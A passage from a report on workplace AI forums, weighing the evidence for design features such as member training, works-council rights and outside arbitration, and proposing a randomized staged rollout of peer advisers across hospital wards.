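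Wider conflict can also stop a forum. At Kaiser Permanente, a pay dispute held up the AI agreement for about seven months. This delayed setting up a forum, but there seems to be no clear record of an established AI forum collapsing during a strike. The Norwegian contact centre suggests one remedy. When talks there failed, the union could still go to an outside authority whose powers did not depend on good relations with management.

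### Which design features have evidence behind them

Some features of a forum have at least indirect support:

| Feature | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Training for members | Injuries fell at Pennsylvania firms that trained their safety committees | Careful employers may be more likely to provide training |
| Regular exchange of information with management | Finnish firms became more productive and fewer workers lost their jobs | The firms were in a recession, and the councils did not deal with AI |
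| Legal rights over working conditions and dismissals | German plants with works councils kept more workers when robots arrived | Works councils have many rights, and nobody knows which of them mattered |
| Notice and explanation for staff | American union members with such clauses reported more influence | Well-informed members may simply know their contracts better |
| An outside body that can rule on disputes | A regulator in Norway and an arbitrator at Politico each ruled against management | These are single cases, and many disputes never reach a ruling |

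No study seems to have tested whether an AI forum works better with equal numbers, a neutral chair, a seat for agency workers, rotating frontline panels, published members' votes or a 30-day halt, so the case for them relies on argument. Some of these features hardly need a trial. Agency workers, for example, have a claim to a seat because the flags affect them, even if their member never changes a decision. But it would be useful to know whether peer advisers find enough faults to justify 960 hours a year.

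The hospital group could find out cheaply whether its peer advisers make a difference by introducing them in two stages. Half the wards, chosen at random, would get an adviser immediately, and the others would wait six months. Before the second half started, the auditors would check the same number of shifts on every ward and count the uncorrected faults. The difference between the two groups might understate the advisers' value, because a software correction prompted by one adviser would help every ward. The auditors should not count the reports that wards send in, because wards with an adviser would look worse simply for having someone to write the faults down.
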